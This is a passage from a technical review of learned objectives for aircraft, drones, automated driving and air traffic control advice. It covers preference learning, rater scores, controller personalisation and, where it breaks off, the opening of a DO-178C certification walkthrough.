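The Stanford algorithm could treat differences between demonstrations as mistakes, but Cilan's team had only one recording per manoeuvre, because test pilots' simulator time is expensive. The team couldn't tell from one recording which wobbles the pilot intended, so they also drew cleaner versions of the manoeuvres by hand. Policies trained on the hand-drawn versions flew more smoothly but seemed less human.

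Whether that is an improvement depends on what the policy is for. A student learning to fly against human opponents might benefit from realistic imperfections, while a passenger would prefer the smooth version. The test pilots could have compared the two versions for each purpose, but the team didn't report such a test. Cilan and colleagues write that their policies can match the quality of a professional pilot and that test pilots took part in the evaluation, but they give no ratings from those pilots. Their graphs show how closely the jet followed its targets, but not whether the targets were right.

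| | Fast jets | Quadrotor | Trainer jets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the objective | 1,000 synthetic preferences per task | 1,000 answers from one annotator | One pilot's recording per manoeuvre, with hand-set weights |
| Form of the objective | Tree with about 20 leaves | Five neural networks | Eight weighted terms |
| Main evidence | Scores under a known formula | Real flights and the annotator's approval | Closeness to the recording |
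| Tested on a real aircraft | No | Yes | No |

The trainer-jet objective is the easiest to read, because it has few terms and a pilot can look at the target manoeuvre directly. But it only works when engineers can specify in advance what the aircraft should do at each moment. A reward tree can also score unplanned flights, such as a chase after an unpredictable opponent, and a reviewer can still follow its rules. The drone researchers could only suggest what their annotator cared about, but they might have been able to identify it by fitting a tree to the same 1,000 answers.

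### What annotators can't see

The drone's annotator watched animations and could judge the shape and smoothness of a loop. But an annotator can't directly see how much energy the drone uses, or the thrust and body rates the policy uses to control it. Body rates are the speeds at which the drone rotates about its own axes. The researchers warn that people may therefore approve of flying that looks good but is poor from a control engineer's point of view. The camera angle can also change which loop looks better.

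The synthetic preferences for the fast jets avoided this problem in an unrealistic way, because the landing formula had exact values for g-force, thrust and the rate at which thrust changes. A pilot who watches a replay from outside the aircraft can't feel the g-force and may not notice the thrust. The same 1,000 comparisons, if made by a pilot, might therefore contain much less information about those terms. In Cooper and Harper's method, pilots fly the aircraft themselves and feel how it responds.

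The drone researchers suggest showing several camera angles and adding measurements to the animation. For a landing, engineers could display the sink rate, the g-force and the remaining runway. That would help pilots notice differences, but they might then judge the numbers instead of the landing. The engineers would also influence the answers by choosing which numbers to show.

Some requirements may not suit comparisons. The drone's hand-written formula penalises jerky commands to protect the hardware, but an objective learned only from an annotator's choices includes that protection only if the jerkiness is visible in the animation. Bewley and colleagues expect practical systems to benefit from combining learned preferences with some expert knowledge that engineers write in.

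## Automated driving: objectives learned from drivers and raters

On public roads, car companies have tested planners that combine a learned objective with hand-written safety rules. Most of these objectives came from recorded driving. University researchers studied comparisons of simulated drives in small laboratory experiments.

### Choosing which drives to compare

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) describes a program meant to learn a driving objective from as few answers as possible about which of two drives a person prefers. The program keeps many candidate weightings of the objective's features and assigns each a probability. After each answer, it multiplies each candidate's probability by how likely that answer was under that candidate. The results add up to less than 1, and the amount lost is called the volume removed. The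 program designs each pair of drives to remove as much volume as possible on average.

Suppose there are four candidates, each with a share of 0.25. Two mainly value progress and two mainly value distance from other cars. The program could ask either of two questions:

- In the first, one drive overtakes a slow car and the other stays behind it. The two progress candidates predict that the person will choose overtaking with probability 0.9, and the two distance candidates with probability 0.1. If the person chooses overtaking, the shares become 0.225, 0.225, 0.025 and 0.025. They add up to 0.5, so the answer has removed half the volume. Choosing to stay behind would also remove half.
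- In the second, three candidates give the first drive a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.1. The person will choose the first drive with probability 0.7, which removes 0.3, or the second with probability 0.3, which removes 0.7. The average is 0.42, so the program asks the first question instead.

If $p(q)$ is the probability of answer $q$, averaged over the candidates, the expected volume removed is

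$$\sum_q p(q)\,[1 - p(q)].$$

In simulated driving, Sadigh's team learned the objective faster with an algorithm that selected its questions and generated its own drives than with methods that lacked one or both of these features. They then tried the algorithm with real people.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a flaw in the formula. If the two drives are identical, each answer has a probability of 0.5 under every candidate. Either answer then removes half the volume, the most possible, but it shrinks all the shares equally and so provides no information. In practice, the search usually stops at a more useful question before reaching this one, but it can still produce questions that are nearly as bad, such as whether a robot's arm should move at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

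Bıyık's team instead choose the question with the largest information gain, as Lepird did for ACAS X. They write it in a form that shows why it favours easy questions:

$$H(\text{answer}) - \text{average over candidates of } H(\text{answer} \mid \text{candidate}),$$

where $H$ again measures uncertainty. The first term is large when the program can't predict the answer, and the second is small when the person would find the question easy. In the example, overtaking or staying behind is worth 0.53 bits, the second question 0.41 bits, and two identical drives nothing. Bıyık and his co-authors also give each question a cost, such as the time it takes to answer, and stop when no remaining question is worth its cost.

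In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), ten people each answered 150 questions about simulated driving, and about 70 answers were enough to produce safe and sensible driving. The participants' preferences were very similar, though the researchers had told them all to aim for safe and efficient driving. The choice of features can also hide differences between people. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) supplemented hand-written features with one that a neural network learned from people's answers. The resulting objective predicted people's choices better than one based on hand-written features alone, and it produced different driving for each person.

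### Own style and preferred style

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people want a car that copies their own driving, which would be the simplest way to personalise it. Fifteen students, most of them aged 18 to 24, first drove a 9.6-mile route in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. At a later session, they sat as passengers while the simulated car handled some of the same traffic situations in four styles: their own, an aggressive one, a defensive one and another participant's. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings so that the students would not recognise their own drives.

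The students rated each style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers also scored each style's defensiveness from measurements such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed in turns.

Overall, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). Nine of the 15 preferred a different style in at least one of the four tasks. Depending on the task, 80 to 93 percent preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, but 46 to 67 percent were wrong about which style that was. In defensiveness, the style they thought was theirs correlated more closely with the style they preferred (0.86) than with their actual style (0.40). One student complained about a recording of their own driving that "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

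The preference for defensive driving was statistically significant in only two of the four tasks, and in one task the average choice was more aggressive than the students' own driving. The statistical test treated about 60 choices by 15 people as independent, which probably made the result look more certain than it was. The simulator didn't move, so the students couldn't feel braking or cornering and may have misjudged speed.

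Even so, a car that learns its objective from its owner's driving may be too aggressive for the owner as a passenger, and asking owners whether the car should drive like them would not reveal the problem. Basu and her co-authors conclude that people can easily demonstrate how they drive but may be unable to demonstrate how they want to be driven. Comparisons made from the passenger seat measure that preference directly.

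### Learned scores in company planners

Many self-driving cars plan on board, so they use the learned objective while driving. In *An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), Fan, Xia and colleagues at Baidu learned a function that scores the car's speed along a given path. A small neural network turns 21 features, including acceleration, the speed limit and the distance to the nearest obstacle, into a reward at each of 18 moments. The total score weights these moments differently, and the training program learns those weights too.

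The researchers turned recorded driving into comparisons without asking anyone a question. For each recorded situation, the program generates random alternatives and assumes the driver's trajectory was better. If an alternative scores 2 points more than the driver's trajectory, the program incurs a penalty of 2. If the driver's trajectory scores 2 points more, the program gets a credit of only 0.1, so it concentrates on correcting wrong rankings. More than 1,000 hours of driving produced 2.8 billion comparisons. This approach avoids repeatedly solving control problems, the step that makes Abbeel and Ng's method computationally demanding.

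Comparing trajectories only within the same situation also keeps the program from scoring a trajectory highly just because the road was easy. Fan's team compared this method with a network trained to distinguish human trajectories from random ones across all situations at once. Neither version caused a collision in more than 3,400 simulated cases. Forward acceleration changed smoothly enough in 98 percent of cases with the within-situation comparisons and 71 percent with the other network. The team didn't compare either version with a hand-tuned cost function, which the method was meant to replace.

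Cars using the learned score drove more than 25,000 miles on roads between April and July 2018. Fan and his co-authors report good performance, but not how often a safety driver had to intervene. The score was only part of the planner, which optimised it within fixed constraints. *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes the wider system, which handles traffic rules and obstacles with conventional optimisation.

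### Motional's safety filter

The self-driving company Motional separated the learned and hand-written parts more clearly. Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a planner called DriveIRL that works in three steps:

1. A hand-written program generates 50 to 150 trajectories along the route, ranging from hard braking to moderate acceleration.
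2. A hand-written safety filter removes those that could lead to a collision.
3. A neural network scores the rest, and the car follows the one with the highest score.

The filter simulates the car following a trajectory for one second and then braking at 2.5 m/s², while every other vehicle brakes at 3.5 m/s². The trajectory passes if the gap to the vehicle ahead never falls below 1.5 metres. If both cars are travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), the car ahead would stop in 14.3 metres. The self-driving car would need 33.5 metres, including the first second and the time its brakes take to build up. It can therefore keep its speed for the next second only if the gap is at least 33.5 − 14.3 + 1.5 = 20.7 metres.

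The network learned its scores from about 556 hours of skilled driving in central Las Vegas. If $r(\tau)$ is the score of trajectory $\tau$, the model assumes that the driver would choose it with probability

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{r(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{r(\tau')}},$$

which extends the Bradley-Terry model from two options to many. With three trajectories scored 2, 1 and 0, the driver would choose the first 67 percent of the time. Training adjusts the network to make the drivers' recorded choices as probable as possible. Its inputs include the time to a possible collision, the gap to the car ahead, how closely the trajectory follows the speed limit, and how smooth it is.

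Phan-Minh's team compared DriveIRL with a hand-written car-following formula in 3,000 simulated test scenarios.

| | Collision rate | Rate of coming within 1.5 m of the car ahead | Comfort score | Distance from the human's drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human drivers | 0% | 0% | 0.98 | 0 |
| Learned score with safety filter | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.82 | 2.2 |
| Learned score alone | 0.3% | 1.7% | 0.83 | 2.4 |
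| Hand-written formula | 0.5% | 1.9% | 0.90 | 4.5 |

The learned planner drove much more like a person than the formula did, but less comfortably. Its advantage in collisions is uncertain because rates this low represent only a handful of crashes, and because the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements and could not react to the simulated car.

On the Las Vegas Strip, the planner drove 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route without the filter. The safety driver took over where the rules of the test required it, and twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, the planner drove 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the safety driver took over only where the rules required it. These drives show that the planner could cope with heavy traffic, but fewer than 20 miles of driving is almost no evidence of how often it would crash.

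### Rated trajectories for rare situations

Recorded driving shows only one response to each situation, although several may be good. For example, a car can pass a fallen box on either side. If engineers judge a plan by its average distance from the recorded path, a safe pass on the other side counts as a large error. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from the self-driving company Waymo, addresses this with human ratings.

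The dataset contains 4,021 short recordings of situations that make up less than 0.03 percent of ordinary driving, such as a falling scooter or a flock of birds on the road. A program proposes up to 64 trajectories for a critical moment and narrows them to a varied set, usually fewer than 12. Trained raters pick three of these, including at least one good one, and score each from 0 to 10. Each trajectory starts with 10 points, and raters deduct 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. They can deduct more if a trajectory has several faults.

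These deductions are effectively hand-written weights. Taken literally, they give 8 points both to an unsafe trajectory with no other faults and to a safe, legal one that brakes unnecessarily and makes slow progress. The ratings therefore depend on which faults the raters identify and on how much Waymo decided each fault should matter.

To evaluate a new plan, Xu's team compute a rater feedback score. They compare the plan with each rated trajectory after three and five seconds, and use the rating $s$ that gives the best result:

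$$s \times 0.1^{\max(d - 1,\; 0)}.$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two positions as a multiple of the permitted error. At speeds of 11 m/s or more, the permitted error after three seconds is 4 metres along the road and 1 metre sideways. Suppose a plan matches a trajectory rated 10, except that it's 4.8 metres too far ahead after three seconds. Then $d$ is 1.2 and the score at that moment is 6.3. If the plan is within the permitted error after five seconds, it scores 10 at that moment, and the average of the two scores is 8.2.

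No plan can score below 4, so a harmless wrong turn can get the same score as a plan that hits a pedestrian. The score can rank reasonable plans, but it doesn't measure how dangerous bad plans are.

Developers soon used the score as a training objective as well as a test. Three of the models submitted to Waymo's public leaderboard are built on the same language model, but their developers trained them differently:

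| Model | Reward in the final stage of training | Rater feedback score |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Closeness to the recorded path | 7.556 |
| HMVLM | No reinforcement learning | 7.736 |
| Poutine | Rater feedback score | 7.986 |

Xu and colleagues attribute much of Poutine's advantage to its reward. This is plausible, but the three models also learned from different datasets, and Poutine had the benefit of training on the score later used to evaluate it. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) still uses the score to compare driving models. The published results it lists include 7.84 for SimWAM and 7.856 for FROST-Drive.

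It's unclear whether differences this small mean anything. Waymo's researchers don't report how many raters took part or how often two raters gave the same trajectory the same score. If raters typically differ by a point, a model could gain a few hundredths of a point by fitting the habits of one group of raters.

### Fine-tuning towards a driving style

*Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) presents TrajHF, a method intended to change a driving model's style after its initial training. The researchers, from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and several universities, argue that a model trained on ordinary driving learns the most common behaviour and neglects less common styles.

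They found situations where style matters by looking at moments when human drivers had taken over from the car, which they sorted into six classes such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative". They used these to identify similar situations in a much larger collection of driving data. The resulting preference dataset contains 4,489 clips of aggressive driving. For each situation, the model generates eight trajectories, and each receives the reward

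$$R = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\text{average}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\text{final}},$$

where the two distances measure how far the trajectory is from the recorded aggressive one, on average and at the end. Training makes the trajectories with above-average rewards more likely. An extra term discourages the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour.

This reward measures only how close a trajectory is to the recordings chosen for imitation. People's reactions helped the team choose those recordings, but no one's comparisons determine the reward, despite the method's name. Li and his co-authors themselves warn that such distances measure style poorly, since a trajectory can overtake a cyclist as intended and still be far from the recorded path.

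The team therefore used comparisons to evaluate the model. Five professional annotators saw pairs of trajectories for 199 clips, without knowing which model had produced which, and chose the one that better matched the required style. They judged the fine-tuned model better than or equal to the original in 75 percent of cases. They did so in 65 percent of cases for a model that the team had simply trained further on the same aggressive recordings.

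These percentages count ties in favour of the new model, so a model identical to the original would score 100 percent. The annotators preferred the original to the TrajHF model in about 25 percent of cases, and to the model given ordinary training in about 35 percent. The team had also picked clips where the original model was far from the required style, which left much room for improvement. They averaged the five annotators' answers and gave no figure for how often the annotators agreed. The annotators judged only style, so their answers don't show whether the new driving was safer or more pleasant.

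### When recorded drivers set a bad example

Even skilled drivers follow too closely at times. In Motional's recordings, the car was less than 1.7 seconds behind the vehicle ahead in 6.2 percent of scenarios. Fan's team at Baidu assumes that the human trajectory is, on average, among the best available. This assumption allows for occasional mistakes but not for bad habits that most drivers share. If nearly everyone drives slightly over the limit, the algorithm will learn to treat speeding as good driving, and more data from the same drivers will not correct the error.

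One remedy is to remove bad examples before training. DriveIRL learns from the generated trajectory closest to what the driver did, and Phan-Minh's team first discards any that might be unsafe. When they skipped this step, the collision rate in simulation rose from 0.1 to 3.6 percent, and the rate of coming within 1.5 metres of the car ahead from 1.5 to 4.9 percent. The drivers may not have caused all the unsafe examples, since the generated trajectories only approximate their driving. But the result shows how much a learned score can depend on which examples engineers leave out.

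A safety filter also limits the damage from a badly learned score, but only for the hazards it checks. DriveIRL's filter checks the distance to other vehicles. The speed limit was instead one of the network's inputs, so the network could learn to exceed it as often as the drivers did. Motional's tests provide little evidence about this because traffic on the Strip was slow. The limit there was 15 metres per second, and the car went faster than 9.6 in only about 18 percent of the recorded scenarios.

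A fixed rule, such as discarding every trajectory that breaks the speed limit, can be wrong in an emergency. Xu and colleagues point out that a car may reasonably partly leave the road to avoid a crash, although common automatic scores penalise this heavily. Raters can allow for such exceptions. They can also mark down speeding that most drivers would consider normal, which is an advantage of ratings over recordings.

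### What raters can't judge from a recording

Waymo's raters see camera images, a map and plots of the candidate trajectories. They can also move forward in time to see what the other road users did next. This helps them spot collisions, but it gives them information the driver didn't have. If a car slows down for a child standing at the kerb and the child stays there, a rater who has seen the outcome may deduct a point for unnecessary braking, even though slowing down was right.

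The recorded road users don't react to the candidate trajectories. If a trajectory cuts in front of another car, that car continues as recorded, so the rater has to guess whether its driver would have braked, and how hard.

Waymo's instructions partly address the effect of hindsight. Raters must find the earliest moment at which the critical event is visible and explain their choice, which directs their attention to what the driver could have known. Waymo could also hide the rest of the recording until the rater has given a first score, then measure the effect of hindsight by comparing that score with a second one given after the rater has seen the rest.

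Like pilots watching a replay, raters can't feel the vehicle move. Engineers can partly make up for this by measuring acceleration and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) and setting limits on them. But a passenger's tolerance for braking probably depends on whether they can see a reason for it, which a fixed limit ignores. DriveIRL instead feeds jerk and sideways acceleration into its scoring network, which learns from recorded driving how much they matter. Asking passengers to compare real rides on a test track would give better evidence of what they find comfortable, but each answer would cost much more.

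Waymo's score is based on a five-second plan that the car does not carry out. In real driving, a car would replan many times in those five seconds, and small errors could build up or cancel out. Xu's team acknowledges this limitation, but chose the test because realistically simulating the car's sensors was too expensive.

### Passengers, other road users and the law

How a car drives also affects people outside it. In one example that Li and colleagues present as a success, the original model stays behind pedestrians or cyclists on a road with a parked vehicle and an oncoming one, while the fine-tuned model crosses into the opposite lane to pass them. The researchers describe this as more aggressive and more efficient, but the people being overtaken and the oncoming driver might have preferred the original model's behavior.

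TrajHF also learned from takeovers, which record only the reactions of people inside the car. A driver tired of waiting behind a cyclist can take over and pass, but a cyclist who feels threatened has no way to record an objection. Such data therefore tend to favour the people in the car, even if every takeover was reasonable.

One response is to keep preferences within limits that protect everyone else. In DriveIRL, the safety filter acts before the learned score, so a passenger's preference for short gaps can't bring back a trajectory that the filter has removed. The law can set further limits, such as the standard of careful driving that regulators apply to automated vehicles. Under Waymo's rating rules, by contrast, unsafe or illegal driving lowers the score, but good performance elsewhere can partly offset the deduction.

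Limits don't fully determine how a car should drive within them. Two ways of passing a cyclist may both be legal and avoid a collision, yet one may leave twice as much room. The cyclist will care about the difference even if a passenger in a hurry doesn't. Developers could ask cyclists and pedestrians to compare the same manoeuvres from their own viewpoint and fit a separate objective for each group, as Bewley and colleagues suggested for pilots who disagree. Neither Waymo nor Li Auto reports doing so. If the groups' objectives conflicted, someone would still have to decide how long to delay a passenger for a cyclist's comfort.

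## Air traffic controllers: automation that copies an individual's solutions

Air traffic controllers often disagree about how to handle the same traffic, and researchers have measured how often controllers disagree with their own earlier decisions. The measurements come from work on software that advises controllers on how to keep aircraft apart. Some versions of the software copy each controller's own solutions.

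A controller has to act when two aircraft are in conflict, meaning they are on course to pass within 5 nautical miles of each other with less than 1,000 feet between them vertically. Suppose one aircraft is flying north and another east, and both will reach the same point at the same height and time. The controller can turn the northbound aircraft left, so that it passes behind the other, or right, so that it passes in front. The controller could also turn the eastbound aircraft, turn both, or change either one's speed or height. Several of these solutions may be safe, but they differ in how much they delay each aircraft and how much room they leave between the two.

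### Advice from the controller's own past

Several earlier attempts to automate this task failed because controllers didn't accept the advice. Hilburn, Westin and Borst suspected that the software solved conflicts too differently from the people using it. They use the term strategic conformance for how closely a system's apparent way of solving problems matches the operator's.

Westin's (2017) thesis, *Strategic Conformance*, describes an experiment that tested the idea with recorded solutions, because no software could solve conflicts exactly as a given controller would. Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland first resolved simulated conflicts by hand. About three weeks later, they met the same conflicts again, but the researchers had rotated the traffic and renamed the waypoints. What seemed to be an automated system suggested a solution to each conflict, and the controller had 15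 seconds to accept or reject it. Half the suggestions were the controller's own earlier solutions, and the other half were a colleague's different but workable solutions.

| Source of the advice | Accepted | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| The controller's own earlier solution | 192 of 256 (75.0%) | 4.9 seconds |
| A colleague's different solution | 145 of 256 (56.6%) | 5.9 seconds |

Controllers clearly favoured their own solutions, yet they rejected 64 of them. They said afterwards that they hadn't recognised any as their own.

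The amount of traffic affected acceptance about as much as the source of the advice did. Controllers accepted 74.6 percent of suggestions in busy traffic and 57.0 percent in quiet traffic, perhaps because they had less time to evaluate suggestions when traffic was busy. They also accepted more than half of the solutions that differed from their own. An acceptance therefore shows that the solution was good enough at that moment, but not that the controller preferred it to the alternatives.

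The simulation was also simpler than real traffic. It had no wind, ran at four times normal speed and kept every aircraft at one height. *Identifying Potential Conflicts and Corresponding Resolutions in the Upper Airspace*, a German Aerospace Center study of real traffic data, found that controllers had resolved 3,720 potential conflicts by changing an aircraft's height and only 135 by turning one.

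### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

The researchers tried to explain the 64 rejections in a follow-up study of 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2015, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*). Each controller resolved the same right-angle conflict four times, mixed in with other traffic.

How consistent the controllers seemed depended on how the researchers described a solution. Only three consistently turned the same aircraft to the right. However, 11 were consistent about where the first aircraft they turned would pass. Seven sent it behind the other aircraft and four sent it in front. The remaining three did each twice. Controllers can have a stable strategy while varying the details, so software that copies the details may miss it.

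The controllers' stated preferences did not match their solutions, just as the students misidentified their own driving style. In seven controllers' solutions, aircraft A consistently passed behind aircraft B. In the questionnaire, however, nobody said they would send A behind B, and four said they would send B behind A.

Some of the 64 rejections may therefore reflect ordinary variation, and others may have occurred because the automation copied the wrong feature of a solution. According to the follow-up paper, some of the "own" solutions in the first experiment were averages of a controller's repeated attempts rather than exact replays.

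Another possible explanation was distrust of machines. The researchers told five experienced controllers that some advice came from a colleague and some from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of 20 suggestions, so the test could show almost no difference between the two sources. Two respondents admitted accepting advice they disagreed with.

The nine trainees accepted 14 of the 18 suggestions based on their own solutions (77.8 percent) and 12 of the 18 others (66.7 percent). This difference could easily be due to chance.

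### Models of individual controllers

Replays work only for conflicts a controller has already solved. To advise on new ones, researchers trained models to predict what a particular person would do. In *Conformal automation for air traffic control using convolutional neural networks*, Van Rooijen, Ellerbroek and colleagues (2019) trained a separate neural network on the solutions of each of 12 novices. These personal models predicted each novice's choices better than models trained on everyone's data, and worked best for the most consistent participants.

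*Enhancing Air Traffic Conflict Resolution Through Machine Learning* (Guleria, 2024), a thesis, modelled eight professional controllers. The models predict a solution one decision at a time, including which aircraft to turn, when to start and how far to turn it. When controllers later evaluated solutions, they picked ones that matched their own strategies in over 70 percent of scenarios.

Such models need a lot of data. According to *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025), Guleria and co-workers recorded more than 570 conflicts to build models of just two controllers, and those models could predict only turns.

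Most of this work is behaviour cloning, but the 2025 survey describes a study by Regtuit, Borst and van Kampen that came closer to learning an objective. They clustered a controller's solutions to separate the main strategy from occasional departures, then rewarded a learning program for following that strategy. In a test, they told a controller to switch between three strategies, and the clustering recovered all three.

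### Personal, group and optimised advice

The European research project MAHALO compared three kinds of advice in one experiment, with 34 professional controllers in Italy and Sweden. Westin, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, analysed the results of 32 of them. Each controller first solved six conflicts six times. The researchers then prepared the advice:

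- **Personal advice** was meant to match the individual controller. There was too little data to train a network for each person, so the researchers looked for patterns in each controller's six solutions to a conflict and built the personal models by hand.
- **Group advice** came from a neural network trained on many controllers' solutions, 720 for the Italian experiment and 1,296 for the Swedish one.
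- **Optimised advice** came from a reinforcement learning program that tried to keep the aircraft apart with as little deviation from their flight paths as possible. It used none of the controllers' solutions.

Four to six weeks later, the controllers received all three kinds of advice on two of the conflicts. They could accept a suggestion unchanged, adjust the heading slightly (a "nudge") or change it more. Only the Swedish controllers could reject a suggestion.

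| Site and angle between the flight paths | Agreement with the advice | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68° | Highest for optimised | Accepted optimised; nudged personal and group |
| Italy, 134° | Depended on how much explanation came with it | No clear difference |
| Sweden, 68° | Higher for personal and optimised than for group | Accepted personal; often changed the other two |
| Sweden, 134° | Higher for personal and group than for optimised | Accepted personal and group; often changed optimised |

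The kind of advice affected workload in only one of the four cases, the 134° conflict in Italy. Workload ratings there were lowest with personal advice, higher with group advice and highest with optimised advice, but no two kinds differed significantly.

One reason for the mixed results is that "optimised" meant different things at the two sites. The Italian version gave its advice early and aimed to keep aircraft about 7 nautical miles apart. The Swedish version gave it later and aimed for about 10.5, more than twice the legal minimum. The researchers had given the program different timing and separation options at each site, so their choices helped determine what counted as optimal.

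The personal models were also weak. When advice for the 68° conflict in Italy came without an explanation, controllers rated the personal advice as less like their own solution than the optimised advice. Six examples were a poor basis for a model because most controllers had varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction, or how much room they left.

Controllers whose usual separation margin was close to the optimised advice generally responded to it better. In the 134° conflict in Italy, when the software displayed its target separation, the median change controllers made to it was zero in this group and 2.57 nautical miles in the other. Explanations didn't raise acceptance overall, probably because they made any mismatch easier to see.

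### Copying habits or improving on them

The best argument for personal advice is that it could help controllers accept new software. Controllers may avoid a system they don't trust, and so never get the experience they need to trust it. In the 2015 paper, Westin and colleagues therefore suggest starting with advice that matches the controller's own solutions and gradually moving towards better ones.

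A compromise is also possible from the start. In a later study by Guleria and co-workers, which the 2025 survey summarises, a program gave each candidate solution a score $C$ for similarity to the controller's usual behaviour and a score $E$ for efficiency, then chose the candidate with the highest weighted sum. With a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, this can be written as

$$\lambda C + (1-\lambda)E.$$

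Suppose the controller's usual solution scores 1.0 for similarity and 0.4 for efficiency, the fastest solution scores 0.3 and 1.0, and a compromise scores 0.8 on both. With a weight of 0.5 on similarity, the totals are 0.70, 0.65 and 0.80, so the program picks the compromise. With a weight of 0.9, it picks the usual solution. Controllers in the study liked the personal advice best, with the balanced advice close behind and the most efficient advice last. Someone still has to choose the weight, as with any hand-written objective.

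The main objection is that controllers may trust familiar advice even when it is poor. Westin warns in the thesis that personalised systems can influence acceptance and trust regardless of how well they perform. If a controller habitually turns aircraft too late, a system that copies the controller faithfully will recommend late turns, and the controller may take this as confirmation. Advice that always matches the controller's own plan also can't reveal the controller's mistakes. A MAHALO chart in *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* nevertheless describes a system that matches the controller as "doing the right thing". This assumes that matching is right, which is the point in dispute.

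Personalisation could also cause practical problems. A controller who takes over from a colleague has to understand the colleague's plans, which is easier if everyone works in a similar way. According to the survey, software that behaves differently for each user would also be harder to certify.

These experiments mostly measured whether controllers liked the advice, so they provide little evidence about whether following it made traffic safer or more efficient. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, the British researchers Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) have since tested two programs against a professional standard, with instructors grading them on simulator exams from a course for trainee controllers. One program followed rules based on interviews with experts, and the other searched for efficient routes.

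In January 2025, the optimising program met the standard in only one of the four areas: getting aircraft to the agreed height as they left the sector, which its designers had made a fixed constraint. The rules-based program met the standard in none, though instructors gave it higher marks than the optimising program for controlling technique. Its developers revised it using the instructors' comments, and by August it met the standard in every area except safety.

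Both programs failed on safety even though neither let aircraft get too close. Instructors expect every command to keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more and a pilot responds late. For example, a program might let an aircraft climb through another's height because it predicts a gap of 6 miles. A careful controller might stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until it has passed. An optimiser whose objective includes only the predicted gap would score that stop as inefficient.

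Some habits that seem wasteful may therefore protect against events that the objective leaves out. But the exam favours solutions that resemble what instructors teach, and the rules-based program copied experts' shared technique, not one person's habits. The result therefore supports learning from a professional standard more than copying an individual. Instructors' judgements still differ somewhat, as test pilots' do. When at least seven instructors graded each of 19 recordings, their scores had an average rank correlation of 0.59.

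### Personal and group objectives

Inconsistency limits how well any learned objective can predict a person's choices. Suppose a controller sends one aircraft behind another in 85 percent of cases and in front of it in 15 percent, and nothing in the data explains the difference. Two of this controller's decisions, made on different days, will match about 75 percent of the time ($0.85^2 + 0.15^2$). A model that always predicts the usual choice will be right 85 percent of the time, and no model can do better without more information.

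Pooling controllers' choices can hide whether individuals are inconsistent or simply disagree with each other. If six of ten controllers always send an aircraft behind the other and four always send it in front, the overall split is the same as if all ten sent it behind 60 percent of the time. A Bradley-Terry model with one objective for everyone would therefore give passing behind the same small advantage in both cases. Personal objectives would help in the first case, but in the second they would mostly fit random variation. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to record who made each choice and repeat some of the conflicts.

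An average can also be a value that few people prefer. In MAHALO, the controllers' usual separation margins tended to form two clusters. If half the controllers like 6 nautical miles and half like 10, an objective set to 8 will seem wastefully large to the first group and too small to the second.

Westin and colleagues suggest letting controllers adjust the separation margin in a system that otherwise optimises its advice. This would accommodate a preference that clearly differs between people without copying everything else they do. A reviewer could also set a minimum and maximum margin, which would be much harder for habits stored in a neural network.

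## DO-178C: a learned landing objective taken through the process

A manufacturer that wanted to use one of these learned objectives to land an airliner would have to show, among other things, that the software meets its requirements. Manufacturers usually do this by following DO-178C, a standard that RTCA and EUROCAE completed in 2011. The standard sets its own objectives for developers and suggests activities for meeting them, though developers may propose other activities to the certification authority.

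*Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), written for the FAA, reconstructs the argument implicit in DO-178C. In that argument, software is acceptable if its high-level requirements faithfully refine the system requirements and the finished program satisfies those high-level requirements. Most of the other objectives give reasons to be confident that both conditions hold.

### Requirements, code and tests

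The work runs roughly like this:

1. Engineers responsible for the whole system write its requirements, allocate some of them to software, and give the software a level from A to E. They do this under ARP4754B, which also covers validation of the system requirements.
2. Software developers turn the allocated requirements into high-level requirements, which state what the software must do.
3. They break these down into low-level requirements, which *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) describes as the detailed logic that developers can implement.
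4. They write the source code and compile it into a program.
5. They keep records that link every requirement to its code and tests, in both directions. A reviewer can start from a line of code and find the requirement that justifies it.
6. They review each product against the one it came from, write tests from the requirements, and measure how much of the code those tests exercise.

A companion standard, DO-330, covers tools such as compilers and test programs. Developers must qualify a tool if they rely on it instead of doing or checking the work themselves.

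The number of objectives rises with the software level. In DO-178B, the previous edition, Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, counted 28 at Level D, 57 at Level C, 65 at Level B and 66 at Level A. The main additions in DO-178C are similar:

| Level | What developers must show |
|---|---|
| D | High-level requirements are accurate and consistent and trace to the system requirements; the program passes tests based on them |
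| C | Also, low-level requirements and source code pass review and trace both ways; the tests run every statement |
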